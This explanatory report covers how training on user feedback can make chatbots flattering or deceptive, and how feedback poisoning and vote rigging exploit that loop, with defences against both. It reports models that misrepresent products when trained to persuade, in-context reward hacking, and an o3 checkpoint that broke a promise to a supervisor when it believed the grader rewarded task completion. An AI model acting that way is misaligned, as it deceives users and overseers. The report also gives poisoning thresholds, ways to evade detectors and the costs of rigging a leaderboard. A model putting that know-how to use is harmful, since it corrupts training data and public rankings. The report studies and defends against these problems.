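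*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes controlled experiments with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The experiments measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether participants changed their beliefs or made different decisions with real stakes. They did not test the effects of training on feedback, but a similar design could compare a model before and after such training.

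### Competing for an audience

False claims can win higher ratings when raters can't check them, even if the raters aren't unusually vulnerable. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

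The model wrote two messages for each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, and twenty simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all twenty, using a short biography for each, and saw the messages but not the sources. One training method used only the winning messages, while the other also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

The table shows how often each trained model beat its original version on new material, in percentage points above the 50% expected from a tie. It also gives the share of messages that an automated judge flagged for misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

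| Task and model | Flagged before | Winners only: gain | Winners only: flagged | With comments: gain | With comments: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | +0.1 | 1.4% | +0.5 | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | +6.3 | 2.4% | +5.9 | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | +2.4 | 7.0% | +3.0 | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | +4.2 | 6.4% | +4.9 | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | +5.4 | 4.0% | +7.5 | 4.8% |
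| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | +2.8 | 6.6% | +2.4 | 5.5% |

Populist language in campaign statements also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly more common but stayed below 2%.

The abstract makes these effects sound larger. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. It also pairs some gains with harms from different training runs. It lists a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain comes from training on winners only, which raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise comes from training with comments. For elections, the abstract pairs a gain from Llama with harms from Qwen.

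The trade-off between success and honesty is also less consistent than the title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won hardly any more customers, while Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation.

The judge, GPT-4o, labeled each message using yes-or-no questions. A message counted as disinformation if it contained a number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. Raising the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80 therefore counted, but inventing a quotation without a number didn't. A message counted as populist if it used charged phrases such as "take back". El and Zou's examples of misrepresentation include a pitch in which the model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

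El and Zou checked the judge against human labels on 20 messages for each kind of harm. It agreed well with them except on unsafe encouragement, where it missed four of the ten harmful cases. Twenty messages are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 or 2%, which would be enough to explain some of the lowest rates in the table. The increases after training are more trustworthy than the rates themselves, since false alarms should affect the measurements about equally before and after training.

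The researchers also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populist language by 19% relative to the original models, but election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. So the findings on misrepresentation and populism are fairly robust, while those on disinformation depend more on how the researchers simulate the audience.

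Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches. In 925 choices between pairs of pitches for 49 products, 38 participants chose the trained model's version 56.2% of the time, close to the result in simulation. The reported significance test treats all the choices as independent, although 19 people judged each pair. By the formula for grouped raters, a correlation of about 0.15 between choices on the same pair would make the result insignificant at the 5% level. The experiment also doesn't show that false claims made the pitches appealing.

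### Drift without retraining

A system can drift towards what its audience rewards even if nobody retrains it. Suppose a company has an AI agent write posts, shows it the likes and comments, and asks it to improve the next post. These reactions then influence the agent's writing much as training would. Researchers call it in-context reward hacking when a system uses feedback in its context, the text it is currently working from, to raise a score in ways its designers didn't want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of agents that write increasingly toxic posts to get more engagement on social media.

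Repetition makes this effect much larger. Suppose an agent drafts four versions of a post, which vary in how outraged they sound, and keeps the one that gets the most likes. If likes depended only on outrage, the winner would on average be about one standard deviation more outraged than the previous post. If each new set of four drafts varied by the same amount around the last winner, the tone would move by about ten standard deviations in ten rounds. Picking the best of 40 drafts at once would move it by only 2.2, because all 40 would be variations on the original post. Real audiences care about more than outrage, so actual drift would be slower.

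The published evidence comes mostly from other tasks. *Honesty to Subterfuge* found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could learn to game a task's specification only by reflecting repeatedly on earlier attempts. In *COBALT* (2026), models revised their programs in response to faulty test cases that they could not alter, and even the latest models showed considerable in-context reward hacking. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) similarly describes how, when one model writes and another repeatedly judges, the score can keep rising while the true quality falls.

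None of these experiments measured flattery of a user. But a user's reactions are also part of the conversation, so a chatbot could plausibly become more flattering over a long exchange if the user responds more warmly to its praise than to its criticism. This could happen even if thumbs data were removed from training. Starting a new conversation would prevent it, unless a memory feature carries the earlier reactions over.

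### Siding with the grader over the user

Reinforcement learning might also teach a model to do whatever it expects its grader to reward, a more general behavior than flattery or deception. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for it in four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

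Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its users behave identically whenever the two want the same thing. The researchers therefore gave the model false beliefs under which they disagreed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers according to which graders prefer one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs written in a given style, the measure is

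gap = logit R (grader prefers the style, users don't) − logit R (users prefer it, the grader doesn't),

where logit R is the log-odds of R. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers used training instead of a prompt because a model might recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test.

The average gap across three style choices and 14 coding tests grew between the early and late checkpoints. It also grew when the grader disagreed with OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional EU law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, the gap changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to every authority in the documents. The increase was clear on only some of the tests.

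The choice between single and double quotation marks in code is harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In this test, the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership rather than those of users. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then could complete its task only by using it. When the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion and leadership as wanting honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. With the roles reversed, it did so 9% of the time. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one.

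The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents. Most of the difference therefore came from the model's belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made it keep its promise. This honesty may disappear if the model comes to believe that nobody is grading it or that the grader wants something else.

The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party, and it usually identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The team attributes this to weak training of that model, but the result is a reason to trust the change between checkpoints more than the absolute size of the gap. The method also distinguished models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style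 choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. The grader in the documents was an automated code checker, so the experiment doesn't show what training on user approval would do. If the tendency carries over to that kind of training, a model could learn to satisfy the reward model that predicts thumbs-up, even on topics users never rated. Researchers could test this by replacing the code checker in the documents with a predictor of thumbs-up, and using cases where its score conflicts with what users say they want after they have had time to see the results.

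## How outsiders can exploit the feedback loop

Some people rate a model's replies dishonestly to change what it learns, which researchers call feedback poisoning. It is possible because the training algorithm receives only a conversation and a click. If a vitamin seller gives a thumbs-up to every reply that praises their pills, those clicks look the same as clicks from satisfied users.

Users can give harmful ratings without intending an attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user responded positively when the model broke its safety rules. The user may simply have liked the replies, but training on that reaction would still reinforce them. The table below lists deliberate attack patterns, which differ mainly in the access the attacker needs.

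| Pattern | Who | Access | Gain | Main cost | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user rewards chosen replies | Someone with a grievance or a product to sell | An account and the rating buttons | A false claim or bad habit in the model everyone uses | Time | Many ratings on one narrow subject from one account |
| Coordinated accounts | A company, campaign or hired group | Many accounts | The same, but harder to trace | Accounts | New accounts rating similar conversations at similar times |
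| Label flipping | A paid rater, a contractor or a training platform | The comparison data | Different preferences on a chosen topic | Risk of losing the work | Disagreement with other raters, concentrated on one topic |
| Vote rigging | A developer, its supporters or a rival | A public voting site | A higher rank, publicity and sales | Conversations in which the right model never appears | Accounts that favour one model more than other voters do |

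### Ratings from a single user

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT, 2025) tested how much an ordinary user could change a model. Such a user controls the prompts and ratings, but the model writes the replies, so an attacker has to get it to produce the wanted reply at least some of the time. GPT-5 produced it in about 43% of attempts, which suggests that capable models can still be made to do this.

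The researchers simulated a developer's training using Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rather than training GPT-5 on the resulting ratings. They cross-checked the results on a Qwen model of similar size. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned and the rest ordinary feedback from a public dataset. They trained with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method Williams and colleagues used in their experiments with simulated users.

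To find an upper limit, they first gave the attacker direct access to the training data, which no ordinary user has, letting the attacker write the false answers as well as rate them. The trained model then chose the false answer on 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it on 93% of open questions.

With ratings alone, the attack was much weaker. The researchers tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real. On multiple-choice questions, the share of false answers rose from 5% to 51% in one version of the attack and 65% in another. But when they asked open questions, the model mostly went back to its original answer. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its open answers contained the false claim. Most people ask chatbots open questions, so the results on open questions matter more in practice.

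Ratings changed the model's habits more effectively than they added facts. After training on ratings that favoured code with a security check switched off, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier because the model could already write the code both ways, so the ratings only had to make it choose one more often. Scores on a small test of general knowledge barely changed in any of these experiments, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

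The experiments on fake financial news produced the most worrying result. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack, and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers concluded that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. They think this is because ordinary feedback is mostly about other subjects, so it doesn't contradict the false claim. If this is right, honest ratings protect a popular subject much better than an obscure one.

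None of this shows that the attack works on a deployed product. Hillel and colleagues note that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate. Developers may also filter the feedback, combine it with other rewards, or not train on it. Two hundred examples would be 0.02% of the million Meta used to train its heart model, a fiftieth of the share in the financial news experiment. The training method also matters. With Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of replies, the researchers report an effect of about 11% on multiple choice and 5% on open questions. They call this comparable to KTO, but both figures are far below 51%.

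The training data doesn't show whether 200 ratings came from one account or from 200, so the results apply equally to coordinated accounts. Using more accounts makes the attack more expensive and harder to detect, but doesn't change what the model learns.

### Raters who flip labels

A dishonest paid rater can mark the worse reply in a pair as the better one, which is called label flipping. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), an early study of a malicious annotator, found that mislabelling 0.5% of the data was enough to damage the reward model, but changing the final model took about 5%.

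The attacker may also be the company that runs the training software. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes a platform that finds the comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels. The reward model then learns the wrong preferences on that topic. Checking the raters would not help, because they labeled honestly. A developer that kept its own copy of the labels could compare it with the data the platform used, if the platform disclosed that data.

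Average agreement between raters is a poor test for deliberately flipped labels. Suppose an honest rater agrees with colleagues 70% of the time, and a dishonest one flips every label on a topic that makes up 5% of the work. The dishonest rater's overall agreement falls only to 68%, which could easily be chance, but agreement on that topic falls to 30%. A developer should compare raters topic by topic and include test items with known answers on the topics someone might pay to influence.

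Even a few dishonest raters matter under strong optimisation. If honest raters split evenly between agreeing replies and corrections, and 2% of the votes come from people who always choose agreement, the agreeing reply wins 51% of the time. In the earlier worked example, a bias of about that size raised agreement from 30% to 41% at β = 10.

### How many labels an attacker needs

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derived the minimum number of labels an attacker must flip in a simplified form of DPO. In their model, each reply has a fixed list of numerical features, and training adjusts only how much each feature counts. If the model already behaved as the attacker wanted, the honest comparisons would push it away from that behaviour. To keep it there, the flipped labels must cancel that push. Let G be the push's total strength, measured by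 the length of the gradient of the training loss.

The researchers proved that flipping a label changes the push by a fixed amount, whatever state the model is in. That amount is at most 2β, where β is the weight of the drift penalty (not its inverse, as in the reweighting formula). It follows that

number of flips ≥ G / (2β).

Suppose 100,000 comparisons push back with an average strength of 0.01 each after opposing pushes cancel, and β is 0.1. Then G is 1,000 and the attacker needs at least 5,000 flips, or 5% of the data. With a million similar comparisons, the minimum rises to 50,000. A target closer to the model's honest behaviour makes G smaller, which lowers the minimum number of flips.

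This is only a lower limit, because the available flips may not push in the right direction. Finding the smallest set that works is also computationally hard in general. But attackers can often use fewer flips than in their first attempt. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing unnecessary flips from any existing flipping attack while preserving its effect. The reductions were largest when the reward model used few features relative to the number of comparisons. Developers should therefore not assume that a published attack uses the fewest flips possible.

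An attacker who can't change existing labels may be able to add new comparisons. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika et al., 2025) analysed this case for an attacker who knows everything about the training. According to Yang and colleagues, the paper found that the number of added pairs has to grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset. This seems to contradict the MIT finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

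The two results probably differ because one attacker has a broader goal than the other. The theoretical attacker wants to impose a complete policy, which all the honest data can counteract. The MIT attacker wanted to teach the model one claim or habit that the honest data hardly covered. A large dataset should therefore protect a model's general behaviour better than its behaviour on rare subjects. By this reasoning, making a model more agreeable overall would take a substantial share of the ratings, while making it praise one obscure product might take only a few hundred.

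### Votes rigged on public rankings

Public rankings affect the loop from outside the developer's product. On Chatbot Arena, a user compares two anonymous replies and votes, and the site then reveals which models wrote them. The site ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. A high rank brings publicity, so developers have a reason to build models that voters like. The site has also published many of its votes, which developers can use as comparison data.

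To rig Chatbot Arena's ranking, an attacker first has to work out which model wrote each reply. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used simple statistics about word use to identify a target model with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated attacks on a copy of the site's 1.7 million votes. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 dishonest votes, and moving the lowest-ranked model up four places took 381. Most one-place moves near the top took fewer than 1,000, although pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125. The team worked with the site's developers, who knew of no real attempts at manipulation when the paper appeared.

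*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can also raise a model's rank by rigging votes between two other models. The site estimates all the scores together, so any vote can slightly change the target model's position. According to the abstract, hundreds of votes are enough to improve a model's rank, but the main simulations used 20,000. Those votes raised the target by about ten places, compared with four when the attacker rigged only votes involving the target.

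Other studies report far smaller numbers because they look for the votes with the most influence on a ranking. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that, in a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, flipping 3, removing 5 or adding 9 was enough to change the top model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses in rankings for vision, web design and search.

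These figures measure how fragile a ranking is, not how easy it is to attack. The researchers chose which votes to change with full knowledge of the data, whereas an outsider can't flip or delete other people's votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues made changes at random, the overall order hardly moved. The top place depended on three votes because the two leading models were nearly tied. The same study found that if one model counts as better than another only when their confidence intervals don't overlap, reversing the order takes about 13 times as many changes on average.

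Developers can also exploit a ranking without any dishonest votes. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) cites a case of one developer privately testing 27 variants of a model, and some developers publish only their best variant. This selects for whatever voters favour, including flattery, just as shipping the winner of an A/B test does.

### What an attack costs

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate the price of vote rigging with a formula:

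total cost = ⌈N / m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector.

N is the number of actions the attack needs, m is the number the site allows per account, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. The three costs are the price of one account, the price of one action, and the one-time cost of building the detector that identifies the target model. The researchers estimate that building the detector costs at most $440, for 200 prompts at $2.20 each.

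Moving the second-placed model to first takes 696 votes but about 45,000 actions, because the site has 129 models and the target appears in only about one comparison in 65. The attacker abstains from the others. The table shows what this attack would cost under different defences. The paper gives no price for an account, so the table uses invented prices of $0.50 for an account that needs only an email address and $5 for one that needs a verified phone number.

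| Defences | Accounts | Cost of accounts | Cost of actions and detector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | about $0 | $440 | $440 |
| 100 actions per account, email only | 450 | $225 | $440 | $665 |
| 100 actions per account, verified phone | 450 | $2,250 | $440 | $2,690 |
| 20 actions per account, verified phone | 2,250 | $11,250 | $440 | $11,690 |
| The same, and no repeated prompts | 2,250 | $11,250 | $99,000 | $110,250 |

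In the last row, the attacker has to train a new detector for each prompt, which costs $2.20 per action. The estimate that makes this defence look by far the strongest is probably too high. Min and colleagues trained a single classifier to tell 25 models apart, and it worked well enough on prompts that weren't in its training data. An attacker with such a classifier could write new prompts without paying for new detectors, which would bring the total back to about $12,000.

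The site has to limit conversations as well as votes. If the limit of 20 applied only to votes, the attacker would need 35 accounts, costing $175, instead of 2,250.

Feedback poisoning may be much cheaper, because the attacker already knows which model they are talking to and needs no detector. Suppose that the attack takes 200 ratings, that only every second attempt produces a reply worth rating, and that each $5 account allows 20 actions. The attacker then needs 20 accounts, which cost $100. But if the attack requires 10% of a million training examples, it needs 10,000 accounts and costs $50,000. Nobody can say which figure is closer for a real product until someone tests whether the number or the share of poisoned ratings matters at that scale. (Forging an event outside the conversation has a price of its own.)

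### Rate limits, account checks and caps per user

Rate limits and account checks work best together. If accounts are free, an attacker can get around a rate limit by registering more of them, and if there is no limit, one account is enough even when accounts are expensive. A phone check is little trouble for honest users, who already have a phone, but some will stop giving feedback if they can't remain anonymous, which changes whose opinions the developer collects.

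Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest setting the limit from the behaviour of ordinary users, for example at the median number of queries, but this would inconvenience half of them. A developer who trains on feedback can do better by letting people use and rate the product as much as they like but including only a few ratings from each account in the training data. If the cap is five, an attack that needs 200 ratings needs 40 accounts. The cap also stops a few enthusiastic honest users from dominating the reward.

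A cap across all subjects isn't enough to stop small attacks, because forty accounts are cheap and a few hundred ratings might be most of the feedback on an obscure product. A developer could also limit how much the ratings on any narrow subject can change the reward until people with no connection to the accounts that gave them have judged some of the replies. This limit isn't in the formula, but it would make buying accounts less useful.

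### Detecting unusual raters

Anomaly detection is meant to make dishonest accounts unusable after a few votes, which lowers m in the formula. Huang, Nasr and colleagues compared each user's votes with those expected from honest users. The test caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but not attackers who followed the public ranking in those cases. The researchers then tried publishing a slightly altered ranking so that the test could detect anyone who copied it. Larger alterations made detection easier but made the published ranking less accurate.

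False alarms are another problem. The test allows a 1% chance of flagging an honest user, so testing all 477,322 people in the dataset would flag nearly 4,800 of them by mistake. The average user cast only 3.5 votes, which gives the test little evidence to work with. An attacker would need about 200 accounts to cast 696 votes while keeping each account near that average.

Min and colleagues tested other rules in their simulations. Suspending accounts that kept giving the same response removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent. But an attacker who used all the votes could reduce the detection rate to 20% by mixing in some ordinary votes, while giving up less than 15% of the gain in rank. Even at the strictest setting, discarding votes that contradicted the expected result only reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven.

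Filters that remove surprising ratings are risky for a developer trying to reduce sycophancy. If most users reward flattery, ratings from those who object to it will look unusual, and the filter will remove them. It is safer to look for signs of coordination, such as many new accounts rating the same narrow subject within a few hours, than to penalise unpopular opinions.

### Claims that survive some dishonest votes

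A developer can also assume that some votes are false and calculate how many it would take to overturn a conclusion. Khosravi and Huo imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that model A will beat model B. If the gambler stakes 10% each time, a win multiplies the money by 1.1 and a loss by 0.9. If A has no advantage and every vote is genuine, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Reaching 20 units is therefore good evidence that A is better.

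An attacker can multiply the gambler's money only by a limited factor per vote. A forged win multiplies it by at most 1.1. Changing a genuine loss into a win replaces 0.9 with 1.1, which multiplies it by 1.22. If A wins 1,200 of 2,000 votes, the gambler ends up with about 12 trillion units, which remains above 20 after 284 divisions by 1.1 or 134 divisions by 1.22. The site can then state that A is better unless more than 284 votes were forged, or more than 134 were altered by someone who had seen them. This guarantee holds even if the attacker watches the published figures and chooses the best moment to act.

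On real Chatbot Arena votes, the ranking of clearly separated models could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, or half as many altered ones. The ranking of the closest of the four pairs shown could withstand about 200 forged votes. When Khosravi and Huo simulated a burst of 400 forged votes, the standard confidence intervals supported a false ranking in every run, while their method did so in about 1% of runs.

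A developer who shows users replies from two versions side by side and ships the one they prefer could use the same calculation. If the preference could withstand only 50 forged votes, the developer should not rely on it. The method doesn't identify or remove forged votes, or correct for honest voters who like flattery.

### Robust training

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai try to limit the damage from flipped labels without identifying them. In their simplified model, the damage from a flip depends on how different the two replies are, and the developer can calculate this before training. One version of the defence removes the K pairs that would do the most damage if flipped, and another gives them less weight. An attacker then has to use pairs that do less damage, and so needs more flips for the same effect.

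The researchers prove a limit on how far flipping any K labels can move the trained model, but the developer has to choose K without knowing how many labels are false. If K is too low, the guarantee doesn't apply, and if it is too high, training loses useful data even without an attack. The proof also assumes the simplified model and training that stays close to the starting point. Outside those assumptions, there are only preliminary experiments on small models.

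The loss of data could be a particular problem for efforts to reduce sycophancy. A flattering reply and a frank correction often differ more than two versions of the same answer, so the method might remove many of the comparisons that teach a model to correct its users. Before using it, a developer should check how many of the removed pairs compare agreement with correction. The method also protects only against flipped labels on existing pairs. Users who rate replies in their own conversations add new examples, so caps on each account's contribution are more relevant to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

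## Counting only costly events confirmed from outside

Caps and account checks make dishonest ratings harder to submit, but they don't stop users from sincerely praising flattery. A stricter design gives praise no weight until an attested event follows, which is an event outside the conversation that someone other than the model and the user has confirmed. For example, suppose a tenant asks an assistant how to recover a deposit and clicks thumbs-up on the answer. The conversation earns credit only if an adjudicator later orders the landlord to repay the money. If no ruling arrives before a deadline, the credit stays at zero.

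The event should count whether or not the user gave a thumbs-up. Suppose frank and flattering replies each lead to a favorable ruling on the user's claim in 1% of conversations, and users give a thumbs-up to 45% of frank replies and 60% of flattering ones, regardless of the ruling. A developer who requires both a thumbs-up and a favorable ruling would credit 0.45% of frank replies and 0.60% of flattering ones, which preserves the bias toward flattery. Counting favorable rulings alone would give both the same credit.

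The design as a whole seems to have no established standard. Economists, security researchers and builders of online markets have mostly studied its parts separately.

### What cost and confirmation each contribute

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained when an observer can learn something from a costly action. In his example, an employer can't see which applicants are worth 1 to the firm and which are worth 2. Education to level y costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a level y* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive skip the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

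For feedback, this means that a false report has to be harder to make than a true one. A flat fee doesn't achieve that. If honest users would pay at most $1 to report an outcome and a forger gains $50 from each false report, a $10 fee drives away the honest users and still leaves the forger with a $40 profit. Requiring an adjudicator's order works better, because a tenant who won already has one, while anyone else would have to fake a document or stage a dispute.

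Reddit's paid awards cost money, but nothing outside Reddit confirmed that a post deserved one. In 2020, users could upvote a post for free or pay to give it an award or "gold". *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) used 11 million posts from 100 communities to estimate which features of the writing attracted each kind of approval. Each standard deviation increase in readability raised the odds of a high score by about 40% but had no clear effect on awards or gold. A positive tone slightly raised the odds of an award, and expressions of sadness raised the odds of gold by 6%.

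Paying therefore seems to change what people reward, but there is no sign that they check a claim before spending money on it. Goyal and colleagues treat all three signals as approval, not as a guarantee of accuracy or quality. They didn't measure accuracy, and gold was so rare that they may have missed some effects.

Automated tests take almost no effort to run, but they confirm only what they measure, and if the user wrote them, they may contain the same mistake as the request. Whether a programmer keeps an edit is weaker evidence, because the model may have flattered the programmer. A kept edit counts as confirmed from outside only when someone else is involved, for instance when an independent reviewer approves the change and it still works a month later.

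Limiting reviews to verified buyers adds some cost and some outside confirmation. When Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) collected their data for *Promotional Reviews*, anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night there through its site in the previous six months. The researchers compared 2,931 American hotels that had reviews on both sites. They tested whether a hotel's reviews differed more between the sites when someone had a strong motive to cheat, without trying to identify individual fakes. An independent hotel with a small owner has a stronger motive than a hotel whose owner has 40, because a scandal would hurt all 40.

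They estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel had 120 reviews on the site. A hotel next door to such an independent had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. These figures are differences between kinds of hotel, so they don't give the total number of fakes, and the researchers inferred the cheating without observing it. The evidence on negative reviews is stronger, because the estimates for positive reviews fell by about half when the researchers controlled for other hotel features.

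Expedia's booking requirement probably reduced the number of reviews. Hotels averaged 42 reviews there, about a third as many as on TripAdvisor, although the sites also differed in other ways. A booking also confirms only that the guest paid for a night, not that the guest's opinion is correct.

| Signal | Cost to the person who gives it | What someone else confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Almost none | Nothing |
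| Paid Reddit award | A small payment | Nothing |
| Passing automated tests | Almost none | The program gives the expected results |
| Review by a verified buyer | The price of the purchase | The purchase, but not the opinion |
| Adjudicator's order | Time, effort and perhaps a fee | The tenant's claim succeeded |

### Choosing the event and who confirms it

An event can be costly and confirmed from outside and still reward flattery. A shopper told that an expensive coat looks wonderful on them may buy it, and the bank will confirm the payment. Subscription renewals have the same weakness, since people pay to keep an assistant they like. The developer needs an event that becomes more likely when the advice is right, even if the user didn't enjoy hearing it.

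The developer can check a candidate event, like any other feedback signal, by measuring its reward gap. For example, if sales are more common after the model agrees with a false belief than after it corrects it, training on sales will make the model more sycophantic.

People who design markets for AI agents have proposed several ways to confirm an event. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) describes a draft standard for agents that hire one another without a shared operator. Agents would register their identities on a public blockchain (a record that many computers maintain jointly), such as Ethereum. The blockchain would also record an agent's permission for a client to rate it, but clients would keep the ratings in separate files. The draft included an optional field for proof of payment and a registry for independent checks of an agent's work.

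In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, a contributor described four versions of a deal in which the buyer puts the payment in escrow. Depending on the version, the seller gets the money if a group of voters approves the work, if a trusted third party repeats the job and finds the result valid, if the seller proves cryptographically that the job ran on secure hardware, or if the buyer doesn't object within a set time.

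Repeating the job is the best of these for detecting sycophancy, because it tests the result itself. The hardware proof shows which program ran, but the program may still have given bad advice. Voters may share the user's misconception. Waiting for an objection is the worst choice, since a user who believes a flattering answer has no reason to object.

The deployed registry, which stores ratings on the blockchain, suggests that optional evidence will usually be missing. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all the ratings on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to mid-May. Between 98.7% and 100% of them had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, one of the three, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that agents use. The 2025 draft had required the rated agent to authorise each client's feedback in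 advance, but the deployed contract let any address rate any agent that it didn't own or operate.

Ratings were also cheap. The median cost of a rating ranged from $0.0027 on Base to $0.055 on Ethereum, and one top rating was enough to lift the median agent's score above 90 out of 100. On Base, agents with traceable income had received a median of $0.70, or 259 times the median cost of a rating there.

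Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, got their first funds from a source they shared with other reviewers. Xiong and colleagues took this as a sign of coordination, though unrelated people can also get their first coins from the same place. Without the reviewers who shared a funding source, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings left.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a verifiable payment or task, and that influencing a score cost more when more money depends on it. They also recommend limiting the size of any one rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, yet a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero, because the contract set no sensible limits on rating values. A developer who weights attested events by the money involved should take the same precaution, since one enormous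 transaction could outweigh a thousand ordinary ones.

### Who pays, how long to wait and how to give credit

Where possible, the cost of an event should come from something people would do anyway, because extra fees can leave everyone worse off. In Spence's example, suppose 20% of job applicants are less productive. If nobody gets an education, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.8. If education serves as the signal, the employer can tell the two groups apart, but the less productive applicants get 1 and the more productive keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education. Similarly, a deposit that every user must pay to report an outcome could cost honest users more than the cleaner data is worth to them.

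The developer can bear the cost instead, for example by paying an independent expert to check a random sample of outcomes. This gives fewer events, but they come from a more representative group of users. The expert's pay should not depend on the result.

A longer deadline brings in more outcomes and reduces the bias towards advice that works quickly, but it leaves the developer training on conversations with an outdated model. Nie and colleagues' reward model, for example, lost 15 percentage points of accuracy in three months. The developer should fix the deadline in advance and compare model versions on conversations of the same age. If 40% of rulings arrive within one month and 90% within three, a version with month-old conversations will look less than half as good as an equally good version with three-month-old conversations.

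A successful claim doesn't show that the model helped, because a tenant with strong evidence might have won anyway. When the developer compares two versions of the model, randomly assigning users to them solves this problem. To reward individual replies, the developer can subtract the success rate expected for similar cases, so that the model gets little reward for easy wins.

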